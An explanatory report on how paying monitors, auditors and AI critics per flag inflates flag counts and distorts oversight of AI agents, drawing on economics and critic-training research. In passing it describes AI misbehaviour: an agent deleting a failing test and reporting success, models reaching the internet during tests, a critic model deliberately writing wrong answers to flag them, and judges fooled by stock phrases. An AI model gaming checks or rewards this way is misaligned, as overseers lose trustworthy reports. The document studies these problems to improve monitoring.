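# How rewarding flagged detections distorts AI monitoring and audit results

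## What does it mean to reward a monitor for its flags?

A monitor is a person or program that reviews an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions and raises a flag when something appears to break a rule. Someone then has to check whether the flagged message, file or transcript really breaks the rule, and many flags turn out to be wrong. Yet companies, regulators and customers often judge a monitor by how many flags it raises or how many violations it catches, because those numbers are easy to collect. Once pay, training or legal safety depends on such a number, the monitor or the people who run it can improve the number without finding much more misconduct.

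### Monitors, safety filters and auditors

AI developers now hand much of their own coding and research to AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a command line. Nobody can read everything these agents do. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a summary from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes how companies usually handle this. A separate model, called a monitor, reads the transcripts, which are step-by-step records of what each agent read, wrote and ran. The monitor flags suspicious transcripts, and human reviewers look at those and decide what to do. A typical flagged transcript might show an agent that was told to fix a failing software test but deleted the test and reported success.

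*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, puts the number of transcripts flagged by the AI developer Anthropic's monitors at roughly 100,000 a week, or one to two in every thousand. Software filters and summarises the flagged transcripts, and people review about 50 of them. Flags therefore far outnumber human judgements that something went wrong.

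A safety filter is a monitor that also blocks or removes what it flags. Someone studying for a chemistry exam who asks a chatbot how a nerve agent works and gets a refusal may have run into one. Anthropic describes a filter with two stages. The first uses little compute and checks the model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes as it processes text) across all traffic. Any suspicious exchange then goes to a more powerful classifier, a program that sorts text into permitted and forbidden. A false flag from a filter directly affects the user. The United Nations University (UNU) reports that the previous version of Anthropic's filter wrongly flagged about 1 in 260 legitimate queries.

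An auditor is a person, firm or AI model that examines a system and reports findings. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic and found, among other things, that the company's summary of a survey counted one missing answer as a "no". *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a much larger audit, in which METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reviewed roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries after an incident involving OpenAI's agents and the model-hosting company Hugging Face. The on-site work was planned for two days but took six, and the AI-assisted analysis cost about $400,000. An auditor's finding is also a flag, because it is a claim that something breaks a rule, and it can be wrong.

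### Four ways to reward a detection

The most direct way to reward a monitor for its flags is to train a model on that reward. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model produce many answers, scores each one, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. If the model scores one point for each fault it reports, training pushes it towards reporting faults. False reports earn the same points as true ones unless the developer checks them and deducts points for the false ones.

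A detection can also count towards a performance target for a team or a vendor. Some developers already collect results that could be used for such targets. GovAI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts that the tester has written to contain harmful actions, and count how many the monitor flags. These are planted cases, meaning that the tester knows their true status but does not give it to the monitor. The test is useful, but on its own it measures only missed attacks, so a monitor that flagged every transcript would get a perfect score.

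OpenAI has published a similar figure. According to the trade publication SecurityBrief New Zealand, the company says its monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. GovAI objects that outsiders learn little from this if employees notice only the obvious cases. None of this shows that either company inflates its flags, and both have a reason not to, since false flags use up their reviewers' time. The trouble would start if a manager's bonus or a vendor's contract depended only on the catch figure.

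A monitor can also be rewarded through fees or bounties. The news site NeuronFeed reports that Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for successful attacks on a prototype of its filter. The 183 outside researchers who took part spent more than 3,000 hours on it, but none found a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that gets the model to answer all ten forbidden questions. This bounty required a successful attack. A scheme that pays for each report before anyone has checked it gives people much more reason to submit doubtful ones.

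The last kind of reward is avoiding a legal penalty. If the law fines a company for each violation it misses but doesn't penalize mistaken reports, each extra report lowers the company's risk of a fine and carries little risk of its own. Amazon's reports of suspected child sexual abuse material are an example. No one is paid for flagging, but the incentive works like a bounty because both depend on the benefit of a correct flag and the penalty for a wrong one.

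### What a flag count does and does not measure

Most automated monitors give each item a suspicion score and raise a flag when the score passes a threshold. Moving the threshold changes the number of flags but not the monitor's ability to distinguish good items from bad ones.

Suppose a company's agents produce 100,000 transcripts, of which 500 break a rule and 99,500 are harmless. The company can run the same monitor with a strict threshold, which flags only highly suspicious transcripts, or a loose one, which also flags less suspicious ones.

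| Invented example | How to work it out | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | real violations ÷ all transcripts | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Catch rate | flagged violations ÷ all violations | 80% | 95% |
| False-alarm rate | flagged harmless transcripts ÷ all harmless transcripts | 1% | 10% |
| Real violations flagged | catch rate × 500 | 400 | 475 |
| Harmless transcripts flagged | false-alarm rate × 99,500 | 995 | 9,950 |
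| Total flags | the two rows above, added | 1,395 | 10,425 |
| Flag rate | total flags ÷ all transcripts | 1.4% | 10.4% |
| Precision | flagged violations ÷ total flags | 29% | 4.6% |

Going from strict to loose multiplies the flags by about seven and adds 75 real catches, with about 119 additional false alarms for each one. Those catches could justify thousands of wasted reviews if the violations are agents copying a company's most dangerous model to an outside server, but not if they are breaches of a formatting rule. The flag count doesn't measure how serious the violations are. A manager who saw only the totals, 1,395 one month and 10,425 the next, might also conclude that misconduct had risen sharply, when there were 500 violations in each month.

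Reviewers' time also matters. Suppose reviewers can read 50 flags a week, the figure Pistillo and colleagues give for Anthropic, and pick them at random. (Anthropic instead uses software to narrow the pile first.) In a week they would find about 14 real violations under the strict threshold and two under the loose one. Clearing the full pile would take 28 weeks in the strict case and four years in the loose one. So with a fixed number of reviewers, the monitor with the higher catch rate can lead to fewer confirmed violations.

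The flag count also falls much less than misconduct does when behaviour improves. If the threshold stays strict and the number of violations falls from 500 to 50, the monitor produces about 1,040 flags, of which 40 are real violations and about 1,000 are harmless transcripts. Violations have fallen by 90% but flags by only about a quarter, and precision has dropped from 29% to under 4% even though the monitor hasn't changed. When violations are rare, most flags are false alarms, so the count depends mainly on the false-alarm rate.

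Violations in real systems can be far rarer than in this example. After finding that its models had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. The first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, and one of its Claude models then reviewed those. That review led back to four incidents, all of which the company already knew about. The first pass had almost no precision, but nobody was rewarding it for the number of flags. Anthropic deliberately flagged broadly because a second check would follow, which is sensible when that check takes few resources. Low precision is therefore weak evidence of a bad incentive unless one also knows what the flags were for.

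Comparisons between companies have the same problem. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's monitor raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in five months across tens of millions of transcripts. That is at most one alert per 10,000 transcripts, and Anthropic's rate of one to two per thousand is at least ten times higher. The two rates count different things, so the gap doesn't show that Anthropic's agents misbehave ten times as often. OpenAI's figure covers alerts at one level of severity, many of them triggered by staff who were deliberately provoking the system. Anthropic's covers everything an early layer of monitoring marked for a further look.

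### Goodhart's law and three forms of distortion

The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, an entry in a glossary of open-science terms, quotes the best-known wording, which comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart's own version was about economic policy. It holds that a statistical pattern tends to collapse when someone puts pressure on it to control something, and Goodhart (2006) applies it to the European Central Bank. Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997) is closer to the subject of this report, because it is about the spread of audit through British universities. It describes audit as having "a life of its own that jeopardizes the life it audits".

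*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, as classified by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, and each applies to monitoring. A flag count reflects both real violations and error, so a company that picks the vendor with the highest count selects for error as well as skill (regressional Goodhart). Flags may track violations at ordinary thresholds but not at very loose ones (extremal Goodhart). Raising the number of flags does not necessarily affect the misconduct (causal Goodhart). Finally, a monitor, or a firm that sells one, may game the count on purpose (adversarial Goodhart), which is the only one of the four mechanisms that requires bad faith.

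The flag count can become unreliable in three ways. The simplest is a lower threshold for flagging, as in the table. An engineer can lower it by changing one setting, and a human reviewer can lower it without noticing, by flagging doubtful cases. The change can be detected because precision falls.

An auditor who needs a longer list can also pad it with trivial findings or split one finding into several. If an agent runs the same forbidden command in twelve folders, that could be one violation or twelve, depending on who is counting and why. Padding is harder to see because every item on the list may be true, so precision can stay at 100%. Even in an honest audit, a count gives every finding equal weight, whatever its importance. The METR review, for example, included both the point about the one miscounted survey answer and the criticism that Anthropic's overall argument overlooked a possible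 route to danger, in which AI speeds up AI research substantially before automating it completely.

The remaining distortion is a preference for cases that are easy to count. A leaked password has a recognisable format, and a program can find thousands of them in an afternoon. Working out whether an agent has been quietly weakening a safety experiment could take a skilled person days and might turn up nothing. If a monitor's owner earns the same for either, the monitor will concentrate on passwords. Its flags will be genuine, separate and numerous, and its score on planted cases will also be high if the tester has planted mostly passwords. In a related recommendation, GovAI advises AI companies to make synthetic attacks resemble those a misaligned model might really carry out, since otherwise the share a monitor catches is uninformative.

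## Why does a reward per detection lead to too many flags?

A monitor's reward scheme partly determines how much suspicion it needs before raising a flag, because the scheme sets what the monitor gains by being right and loses by being wrong.

### The decision rule

Suppose a monitor estimates that an item has probability p of being a violation. The monitor earns b if it flags the item and someone confirms the violation. It loses c if the flag is false, and m if it doesn't flag a real violation. It also loses k for every flag, for example in time spent writing the report.

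If the monitor flags the item, its expected payoff is

pb − (1 − p)c − k

If it stays silent, it loses m whenever the item really was a violation, so its expected payoff is

−pm

Flagging is the better choice when the first amount is larger than the second. Collecting everything that contains p on one side gives p(b + c + m) > c + k, or

p > (c + k) / (b + c + m)

The fraction on the right is the monitor's threshold. With $10 per confirmed detection, a $1 charge per false flag, 10 cents of work per flag and no fine for misses, the threshold is $1.10 divided by $11, or 10%. If the monitor estimates a 20% chance of a violation, its expected gain from flagging is $1.10. If it estimates a 5% chance, its expected loss is 55 cents.

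*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a general form of this standard result for programs that sort items into two classes. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a version without the fine for an AI auditor that checks another model's work. Elkan points out that multiplying every amount by the same number changes no decisions. If flags cost nothing to raise, a $1,000 bounty with a $100 fine for false flags leads to the same flags as a $10 bounty with a $1 fine. A higher salary makes no difference either, because the monitor receives it whether or not it flags.

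### How payment schemes move the threshold

The table applies the rule to six schemes, all with 10 cents of work per flag.

| Payment scheme | Calculation | Flags when suspicion exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| $10 for every flag, confirmed or not | $10 is more than $0.10 | 0% (flags everything) |
| $10 per confirmed detection | 0.10 / 10 | 1% |
| $10 fine per miss, no bonus | 0.10 / 10 | 1% |
| $10 per confirmed detection and $10 fine per miss | 0.10 / 20 | 0.5% |
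| $10 per confirmed detection, $1 charge per false flag | 1.10 / 11 | 10% |
| $10 per confirmed detection, $10 charge per false flag | 10.10 / 20 | 50.5% |

When a false flag earns as much as a true one, the monitor flags everything, however weak its suspicion, as soon as the reward exceeds the cost of raising a flag. More generally, Elkan shows that if calling a harmless item a violation costs no more than leaving it alone, the best policy is to call everything a violation.

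Paying only for confirmed flags helps if flags take work. Flagging then pays off on average only when the probability of confirmation exceeds k/b, where k is the cost of producing a flag and b is the bounty. A person who needs ten minutes to write up a flag might value that time at $5, so a $10 bounty gives a threshold of 50%. An AI model that can produce a flag for a tenth of a cent has a threshold of 0.01% under the same bounty. An employer who doubles the bounty because too few reports are coming in halves the threshold.

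A fine for misses works like a bonus for flags, because m and b occupy the same place in the formula. The monitor earns less over the year under the fine, but with either a $10 fine or a $10 bonus, flagging a real violation is worth $10 more than ignoring it. However, the monitor can be fined only for misses that someone discovers. If only one miss in ten is discovered, a $10 fine has the same effect as a $1 bonus.

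The same arithmetic applies to tests of language models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that test instructions state a penalty for wrong answers. If a right answer earns one point, answering is worthwhile above 50% confidence when a wrong answer loses one point, and above 90% confidence when it loses nine.

### Do people and models follow the rule?

The rule can describe an AI monitor even if the monitor doesn't do this calculation. Agarwal and colleagues call a model "incentivized" towards a behaviour if training makes the behaviour more likely, whether or not the model reasons about rewards. If flagging at 2% suspicion gets more reward on average than staying silent, reinforcement learning will tend to make the monitor flag more often in such cases. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes a close parallel in question answering. A reward that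 counts only right answers doesn't penalise guessing, and training on it often makes models give more wrong answers in other subject areas.

People respond to such payments too, though less reliably. In *Homo economicus in visual search*, Navalpakkam, Koch and Perona (2009) asked people to spot a familiar object in a cluttered scene, and varied how often it appeared and what a hit or a miss was worth. The detection rate fell as the object became rarer. But participants behaved as if they were maximising their expected earnings, once the analysis allowed for how people perceive the size of a reward.

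Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023), in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, ran four online experiments. In each, 36 participants searched for several possible targets under a time limit. Higher rewards for the rarer targets led to faster responses and fewer misses than equal rewards did. Rarity still had a stronger effect than reward, and the paper cites two earlier studies with contrary findings. The rewards were points towards a £25 lottery, so the results are weak evidence about salaries. Still, people tend to overlook things they rarely see, and a bonus for rare finds may partly correct that. Whether the extra flags are an improvement depends on what they cost the employer.

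### When is a flag rate too high?

In the example of 100,000 transcripts, the strict threshold produced 400 real detections and 995 false flags, and the loose threshold produced 475 real detections and 9,950 false flags. If the monitor earns $10 per confirmed detection and raising a flag costs it nothing, it earns $4,000 under the strict threshold and $4,750 under the loose one. Switching to the loose threshold therefore earns it $750 more and adds 8,955 false flags. A charge of about 8.4 cents per false flag would remove the gain.

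So small a charge is enough because almost all the extra flags are false. Only 75 of the 9,030 added flags are real, or 0.83%. The decision rule gives the same figure: with a $10 bounty and an 8.4-cent charge, the threshold is 0.83%. Precision under the loose threshold is 4.6%, but that includes the 400 violations that the strict threshold would have caught anyway. An employer who is deciding whether to loosen the threshold should look at the precision of the added flags alone. (A monitor that could choose any setting would probably respond to the charge by stopping somewhere between the two, since some of the added flags are more suspicious than others.)

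If each false flag costs the employer $2 to clear, the extra ones cost $17,910, or about $239 for each of the 75 extra catches. Leaving the bounties aside, the loose threshold is worth having only if an extra catch is worth more than that. If the violations are breaches of a formatting rule, worth $50 each to catch, the employer loses about $14,000 while the monitor earns another $750. If each catch is worth $1,000, the employer gains about $57,000 and should want the loose threshold, even though 95% of the flags are false.

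A high flag rate can therefore be right. It is more useful to define distortion as the gap between the monitor's threshold and the one the employer would choose with the same information. The employer's threshold comes from the same rule, using the employer's own amounts. If clearing a false flag costs $2, the threshold is about 3.8% for violations worth $50 and 0.2% for violations worth $1,000. A monitor can also flag too little. If it pays $10 for each false flag and earns $10 for each detection, it ignores anything below 50% suspicion, far above the 0.2% that the employer would choose for $1,000 violations. A monitor that flags too much because it misjudges the probabilities has a different problem, which changing its pay may not fix.

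A flat bounty cannot reflect how serious each violation is. In Elkan's example of credit-card fraud, a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing an honest one, because the refusal annoys the customer. If the bank approves the payment, it loses the full amount when the payment is fraudulent and earns 2% when it is honest. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $50 payment when the chance of fraud exceeds about 23%, but a $1,000 payment when it exceeds about 4%. A reviewer who earned $10 for every fraud caught, whatever its size, would have no reason to treat the two payments differently.

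Working out the employer's threshold requires a value for each outcome, which few employers will have set. Agarwal and colleagues set these values for an AI auditor that checks code. They assign 1.0 to correct code that the auditor leaves alone, −0.3 to correct code that it flags, 0.5 to a caught error and −1.0 to a missed one. With those values, the auditor should flag code when the chance of an error exceeds about 46%. They treat the numbers more as a ranking than as exact amounts, so the 46% is only illustrative. They keep these values separate from the training rewards, which steer the models' behaviour and can be quite different.

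Counting a loss twice is an easy mistake to make in such a table. Elkan found this mistake in a widely used set of German credit data, which assigns different costs to refusing a good borrower and refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases. A company makes a similar mistake if it credits itself $239 for catching a violation and also charges itself $239 for missing it. Its calculated threshold will then be about half what it should be.

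### Effort moves to what the employer counts

The decision rule applies only to items the monitor has already examined. A monitor also has to decide what to examine and for how long, and a charge for false flags doesn't improve those choices. If it spends the week flagging leaked passwords, every flag may be true, and the charge gives it no reason to look for anything else. The charge doesn't stop padding either, because an auditor who splits one violation into twelve true reports collects the bounty twelve times and never pays the charge.

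*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) is the classic account of this problem. It begins with proposals to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a South Carolina teacher who gave pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating. Factories that pay by the piece have a similar problem when they can count output but can't easily judge its quality.

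In the main version of their model, a worker has one pool of attention to divide among tasks. If pay rises with the measured task and doesn't depend on the unmeasured one, an extra hour on the measured task always earns more. The worker keeps moving hours across until the unmeasured task gets none. A more general version allows the tasks to compete only partly for the worker's time. Leaving aside the worker's dislike of risk, the best rate of pay for an hour of the measured task is then

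B₁ − dB₂

Here B₁ is the value to the employer of an extra hour on the measured task, B₂ is the value of an extra hour on the unmeasured task, and d is the number of hours on the unmeasured task that each extra hour on the measured task displaces.

In an invented case, an hour spent searching for leaked passwords is worth $60 to an AI company, and an hour spent working out whether an agent has been weakening safety experiments is worth $200. If each extra hour on passwords displaces half an hour of the other work, which is worth $100, the best hourly bonus for password work is $60 − $100, or −$40. Any bonus for passwords then leaves the company worse off, even though finding them is useful. If searching for passwords instead made sabotage easier to spot, the company should pay more than $60.

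Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract sometimes has no bonus. In their example, a homeowner hires a building contractor and can measure whether the work finishes on time but not how much care the contractor takes. A job done with no care is worth nothing. Any bonus for punctuality draws all the contractor's attention to finishing on time, so a fixed wage is better, even for a contractor who doesn't mind risk.

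The proof assumes that the contractor will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and divide it as the homeowner prefers, which may not be true of monitors. It might be true of a human reviewer who takes the job seriously, but not of one who stops looking as soon as the bonus disappears. A constant reward gives reinforcement learning nothing to reinforce, so the closest equivalent to a fixed wage for an AI model is not training it on its findings at all.

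If an employer wants to pay a bonus, Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend splitting the job. One worker gets strong incentives for the tasks that are easiest to measure, and another gets weaker incentives for the rest. An AI company could pay a vendor by results to scan for passwords and have salaried investigators look into suspected sabotage. The vendor's bonus would not draw the investigators away from the sabotage cases.

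### Why confirmation before payment is not enough

Paying only for confirmed flags doesn't solve the threshold problem. The $750 calculation already assumed that rule, with perfect confirmation at no cost to the monitor, and the monitor still earned more with the loose threshold. In practice, confirmation also costs money and is sometimes wrong.

If checking a flag costs $2, checking all 10,425 flags under the loose threshold costs $20,850, over four times what the monitor earns from them. An employer who finds that too expensive might check one flag in ten and pay for the rest without checking them. A false flag then earns the monitor $9 on average. To make false flags unprofitable, the employer would have to charge the monitor more than $90 for each one that a check exposes.

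Another option is to check a fixed number of flags and pay only for the confirmed ones. With 50 random checks a week, the monitor would earn about $143 under the strict threshold and $23 under the loose one, because more of the checks would go to false flags. This removes the incentive to flag too many cases, but it may lead the monitor to flag too few, since it would earn most by flagging only the few cases it was nearly certain about.

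Errors by the confirmer matter a lot because so many of the flags are false. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of programs that grade AI answers, reports a test in which a language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to maths problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones. Suppose a confirmer of flags had the same error rates. It would confirm about 3,009 of the 8,955 extra false flags and about 63 of the 75 extra real ones. Moving to the loose threshold would then earn the monitor about $30,700, nearly all of it for false flags, instead of the $750 it would earn if the confirmer made no errors. The charge needed to remove the gain would rise from about 8 cents to about $5.16 per rejected flag.

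The same review describes a stricter program that accepted only 2% of wrong answers but also rejected 39.2% of right ones. With that program as the confirmer, the extra flags would still produce about 179 false confirmations and 46 true ones. These rates come from checking maths answers, so they are unlikely to carry over exactly to reports of misconduct.

Agarwal and colleagues work out when a noisy judge makes it worthwhile to audit everything. In the simplest case, let f be the share of false flags that the judge confirms. A flag on a harmless item then pays whenever

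fb > (1 − f)c + k

Suppose a monitor earns $10 for each confirmed flag, flagging costs it nothing, and the judge confirms a third of false flags. If the charge for a rejected flag is below $5, the monitor earns more on average by flagging items it knows are harmless than by leaving them unflagged.

A monitor in training may also learn which false flags are accepted. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit by Rajan in which the automatic tests used to check AI-written code accepted a wrong fix in 25% to 28.5% of tasks. It also cites controlled arithmetic experiments in which systematic errors of this kind did far more harm to training than random ones, because a model can exploit an error that recurs. Language models used as judges have similar weaknesses. *Checking the Checkers* reports that a single symbol or a stock opening phrase could get wrong answers accepted, on average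 6% of the time by OpenAI's o1 and 81% of the time by Meta's Llama-3-70B. Both models are now old, but larger judges were not reliably safer.

Adding judges helps less than it seems to, since they tend to make the same mistakes. If nine judges each accepted a third of false flags and erred independently, all nine would accept only about one false flag in 20,000. But according to *Checking the Checkers*, nine leading AI judges provide about as much information as two independent votes. Two independent judges with that error rate would both accept one false flag in nine.

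Confirmation is weakest when the confirmer has the same target as the monitor. For example, a head of security might receive a bonus based on the number of confirmed violations while her own staff do the confirming. The decision rule then applies to the staff as well. If they gain from each confirmation and lose nothing when they are wrong, they have reason to confirm on very little evidence. As f approaches 100%, the scheme comes closer to paying for every flag. A department that pays the bounties out of its own budget has the opposite interest and may reject good reports. The confirmer's pay should therefore not depend on its decision.

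## What happens when a language model is trained or asked to find faults?

The decision rule predicts that a monitor will flag on weaker suspicion when the reward for flagging is larger. Language models are convenient for testing this because a developer can change the reward and train the same model again. But even a model that was never rewarded for flagging may report faults that don't exist. The prompt may imply that there is a fault, or the model may be unable to tell good work from bad.

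### CriticGPT

OpenAI trained CriticGPT in 2024 to review code that ChatGPT had written. The critic receives a question and an answer, and writes a critique that quotes passages from the answer and comments on what is wrong with each (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*).

To produce training data, OpenAI paid contractors to edit ChatGPT's code and plant subtle bugs in it. The contractors described each bug as if they had found it in a code review. They also ran an existing critic on the edited code and checked that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though OpenAI didn't enforce this strictly.

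The same contractors then compared three model-written critiques with their own description of the bug. They scored each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it caught the planted bug, whether it left out any serious problem, whether it contained invented bugs or nitpicks (trivial complaints), and how helpful it was overall. OpenAI told them to favour accurate, complete and short critiques. They tended to rate their own descriptions more generously than independent raters did.

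OpenAI next trained a reward model to predict the contractors' overall ratings, then used reinforcement learning to train the critic to write critiques with higher predicted ratings. A false comment could therefore lower the critic's reward only if contractors tended to notice such comments and mark them down.

The last step was a search. The program made the critic quote a passage and comment on it, tried four continuations, kept the two that the reward model scored highest, and made the critic quote another passage. After four rounds it had 28 candidate critiques. It chose the one with the highest value of

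reward-model score + length bonus × number of comments

The length bonus raises a critique's total score for every flag, confirmed or not, while the reward model lowers it for bad ones. In an invented example, the bonus is 0.2 per comment, and a critique with three comments has a reward-model score of 1.0, for a total of 1.6. Adding a doubtful fourth comment raises the total to 1.7 if the reward-model score falls to 0.9, but lowers it to 1.5 if the score falls to 0.7, so the longer critique ranks higher only in the first case. With a larger bonus, more doubtful comments would raise the total.

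### More claims, more bugs, more inventions

CriticGPT found many real bugs. Contractors preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons on code with naturally occurring errors. It also caught far more of the planted bugs than human reviewers did, even though the reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. McAleese and colleagues suggest that the reviewers did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and partly because they didn't know some of the Python libraries.

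Critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but also to contain an invented bug or a nitpick. Models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. Models invented bugs and nitpicked much more than humans did. CriticGPT did so less than ChatGPT, but McAleese and colleagues still call its rate "quite high".

They tried four settings of the length bonus, which produced critiques averaging two, three, four or five comments. As the bonus rose, the critiques missed fewer serious problems but made more spurious claims. The two rates form a trade-off curve, much like the one produced by loosening a monitor's threshold. The critic was the same at every setting, so the extra spurious claims came from how the search chose among its critiques.

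OpenAI couldn't say which point on the curve was best. The critiques were meant to help people produce better training data for ChatGPT, so finding the best point would have required collecting data and training a model separately for each one, which was too expensive. An employer faces the same difficulty when setting a threshold without knowing what a catch or a false alarm is worth.

Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique often deleted comments and less often added their own. These teams of contractor and model missed fewer problems than contractors working alone. They invented problems and nitpicked less than CriticGPT did, but more than contractors working alone. For a given level of completeness, the teams made fewer spurious claims than CriticGPT did by itself at any setting. An invented bug therefore does less harm if a competent person reads the critique before anyone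 acts on it, although some invented bugs still got past the contractors.

OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first reviewer had rated "flawless", most of it not code. When the critic reported a problem, a human reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases judged that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second reviewer gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The critic found problems that people had missed, but this comparison somewhat favors it, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged and the reviewers could see its arguments. The other 76% of flags didn't lead to a substantially lower rating.

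The training data may explain some of the invented faults. Most of the code contained a planted bug, so the critic seldom saw code with nothing to report. OpenAI used planted bugs because contractors agreed less about critiques of unedited code, and critics trained only on unedited code performed badly. But a critic trained on code that is nearly always faulty may report too many faults when only one item in 200 has one.

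### The price of a false alarm in later critics

Most later work on critics has used problems with known answers, so that a program can check the critic's verdict. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing the decision rule directly in *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*. They trained small open models to solve maths problems and to judge whether solutions were right. In the basic version, the critic received a reward of 0.7 for correctly judging a solution right or wrong, and nothing for an incorrect verdict.

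This reward contains no explicit penalty for false alarms, but it has the same effect as one. A critic that calls a right answer wrong gives up the 0.7 it would have earned by passing it. If the critic earns x for flagging a wrong answer and y for passing a right one, flagging pays when the chance that the answer is wrong exceeds

y / (x + y)

Yang and colleagues also trained critics with unequal rewards. The table gives the thresholds that follow from the formula, with an invented fourth case for comparison.

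| Reward for flagging a wrong answer | Reward for passing a right answer | Flagging pays when the chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 43% |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 57% |
| 0.7 | 0 (invented case) | 0% |

The critics changed as predicted. With the 0.8 and 0.6 rewards, the model passed fewer right answers, and the answers it passed were more often right, so both its catch rate and its false-alarm rate went up. The opposite rewards lowered both rates. Only the reward differed between these runs, so this is good evidence that rewarding flags can cause extra flags, at least in a seven-billion-parameter model that judges maths. Yang and colleagues didn't try the fourth case.

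The mix of right and wrong answers in training also matters. If 80% of the answers a critic sees are wrong, a critic that calls every answer wrong earns an average of 0.56 under the basic reward, not far below the 0.70 that a perfect critic earns. Yang and colleagues scaled the rewards so that verdicts on the rarer kind of answer counted more. With the same 80% mix, a critic that always says "wrong" and one that always says "right" would then both earn 0.35, and a critic would have to tell right answers from wrong ones to earn more. Average accuracy on a balanced test rose from 74.9% to 77.4%. Giving the critic equal numbers of right and wrong answers worked slightly better, at 78.6%.

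One of Yang and colleagues' runs failed in a way the decision rule doesn't cover. The model wrote and judged its own answers but was rewarded only for the judging. They report that it seemed to write wrong answers deliberately and then flag all of them. Wrong answers are easy to produce and flagging them is correct, so there were hardly any false flags, and a penalty for them would not have helped. The problem went away when the critic judged a fixed set of prepared answers, or when the model was rewarded for right answers as well as right verdicts. In monitoring, whoever earns money from catching violations should likewise have no control over how many occur.

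### Paying for critiques that help

A right verdict can rest on bad reasoning. A critic that guesses will be right half the time on a balanced set, and an outcome reward, which depends only on the verdict, is the same for a lucky guess as for a real discovery. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a related problem. Its first training runs were unstable because each critique received a single reward, which didn't show which parts had earned it. If a critique with one true comment and four invented ones earns the full reward, training may reinforce all five.

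Several groups judge a critique by what happens when a model uses it to revise the answer. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) describes a method that keeps a critique for training only if the revised answer is right and the critique is relevant and useful. The method checks the critique itself because a strong model may ignore a worthless critique and still reach the right answer.

Yang and colleagues similarly gave their critic a bonus, on top of the basic reward, if the revised answer was right. The bonus was 0.7 if the critic had called the original answer wrong, but only 0.1 if it had called it right. They report that this improved both the model's answers and its verdicts. However, it also means the critic loses very little reward for some false flags. If it calls a right answer wrong and the model keeps that answer, the critic still earns 0.7, compared with 0.8 for passing the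 answer. If the model ignored every false flag and used every true one to correct its mistake, the critic would earn more on average by flagging any answer it thought had more than about a 7% chance of being wrong. If every false flag instead led the model to spoil its answer, that threshold would be about 36%. Both are lower than the 50% threshold under the basic reward alone.

*ReCrit* (2026) bases its reward on whether an answer was right before and after a round of criticism. Turning a wrong answer into a right one earns the largest reward, and turning a right answer into a wrong one carries the largest penalty. Keeping a right answer earns a smaller reward. Leaving a wrong answer wrong carries only a small penalty, because a large one could teach the model to revise blindly.

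A fair test of a critic needs correct work as well as faulty work. *DeepCritic* (2025) scores a critic by the harmonic mean of its accuracy on faulty solutions and its accuracy on correct ones, an average that stays low if either figure is low. A critic that scored 95% on faulty solutions and 20% on correct ones would get 33%, and one that flagged everything would get zero. A critic can write longer critiques and still do well on such tests. *RefCritic* (2025) reports that one critic's output grew from about 500 to 3,500 tokens (word fragments) during training, and that the critic outperformed most earlier ones at locating errors in worked solutions.

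### A bonus for each reported factor

Reviewers with limited time usually look first at what a report presents as most important. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this habit can discourage honest reports, and that the obvious remedy can lead to invented ones.

In one set-up, a language model answers a question and then scores each factor in the question from 0 to 1 for how much it influenced the answer. A verifier tests a factor by changing it several times and counting how often the answer changes. For example, the model is asked which of two candidates is more likely to get a job that requires punctuality. Candidate A is a white man of 28 who arrives on time and has three years' experience. Candidate B is a black woman of 35 who arrives five minutes late and has five years' experience. The model chooses A. Changing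 A to an Asian woman doesn't change the answer, so the honest score for identity is 0. Removing the punctuality requirement does change it, so the honest score for the job's requirements is 1. Of the five factors in the example, only the requirements and the wording of the question affect the answer.

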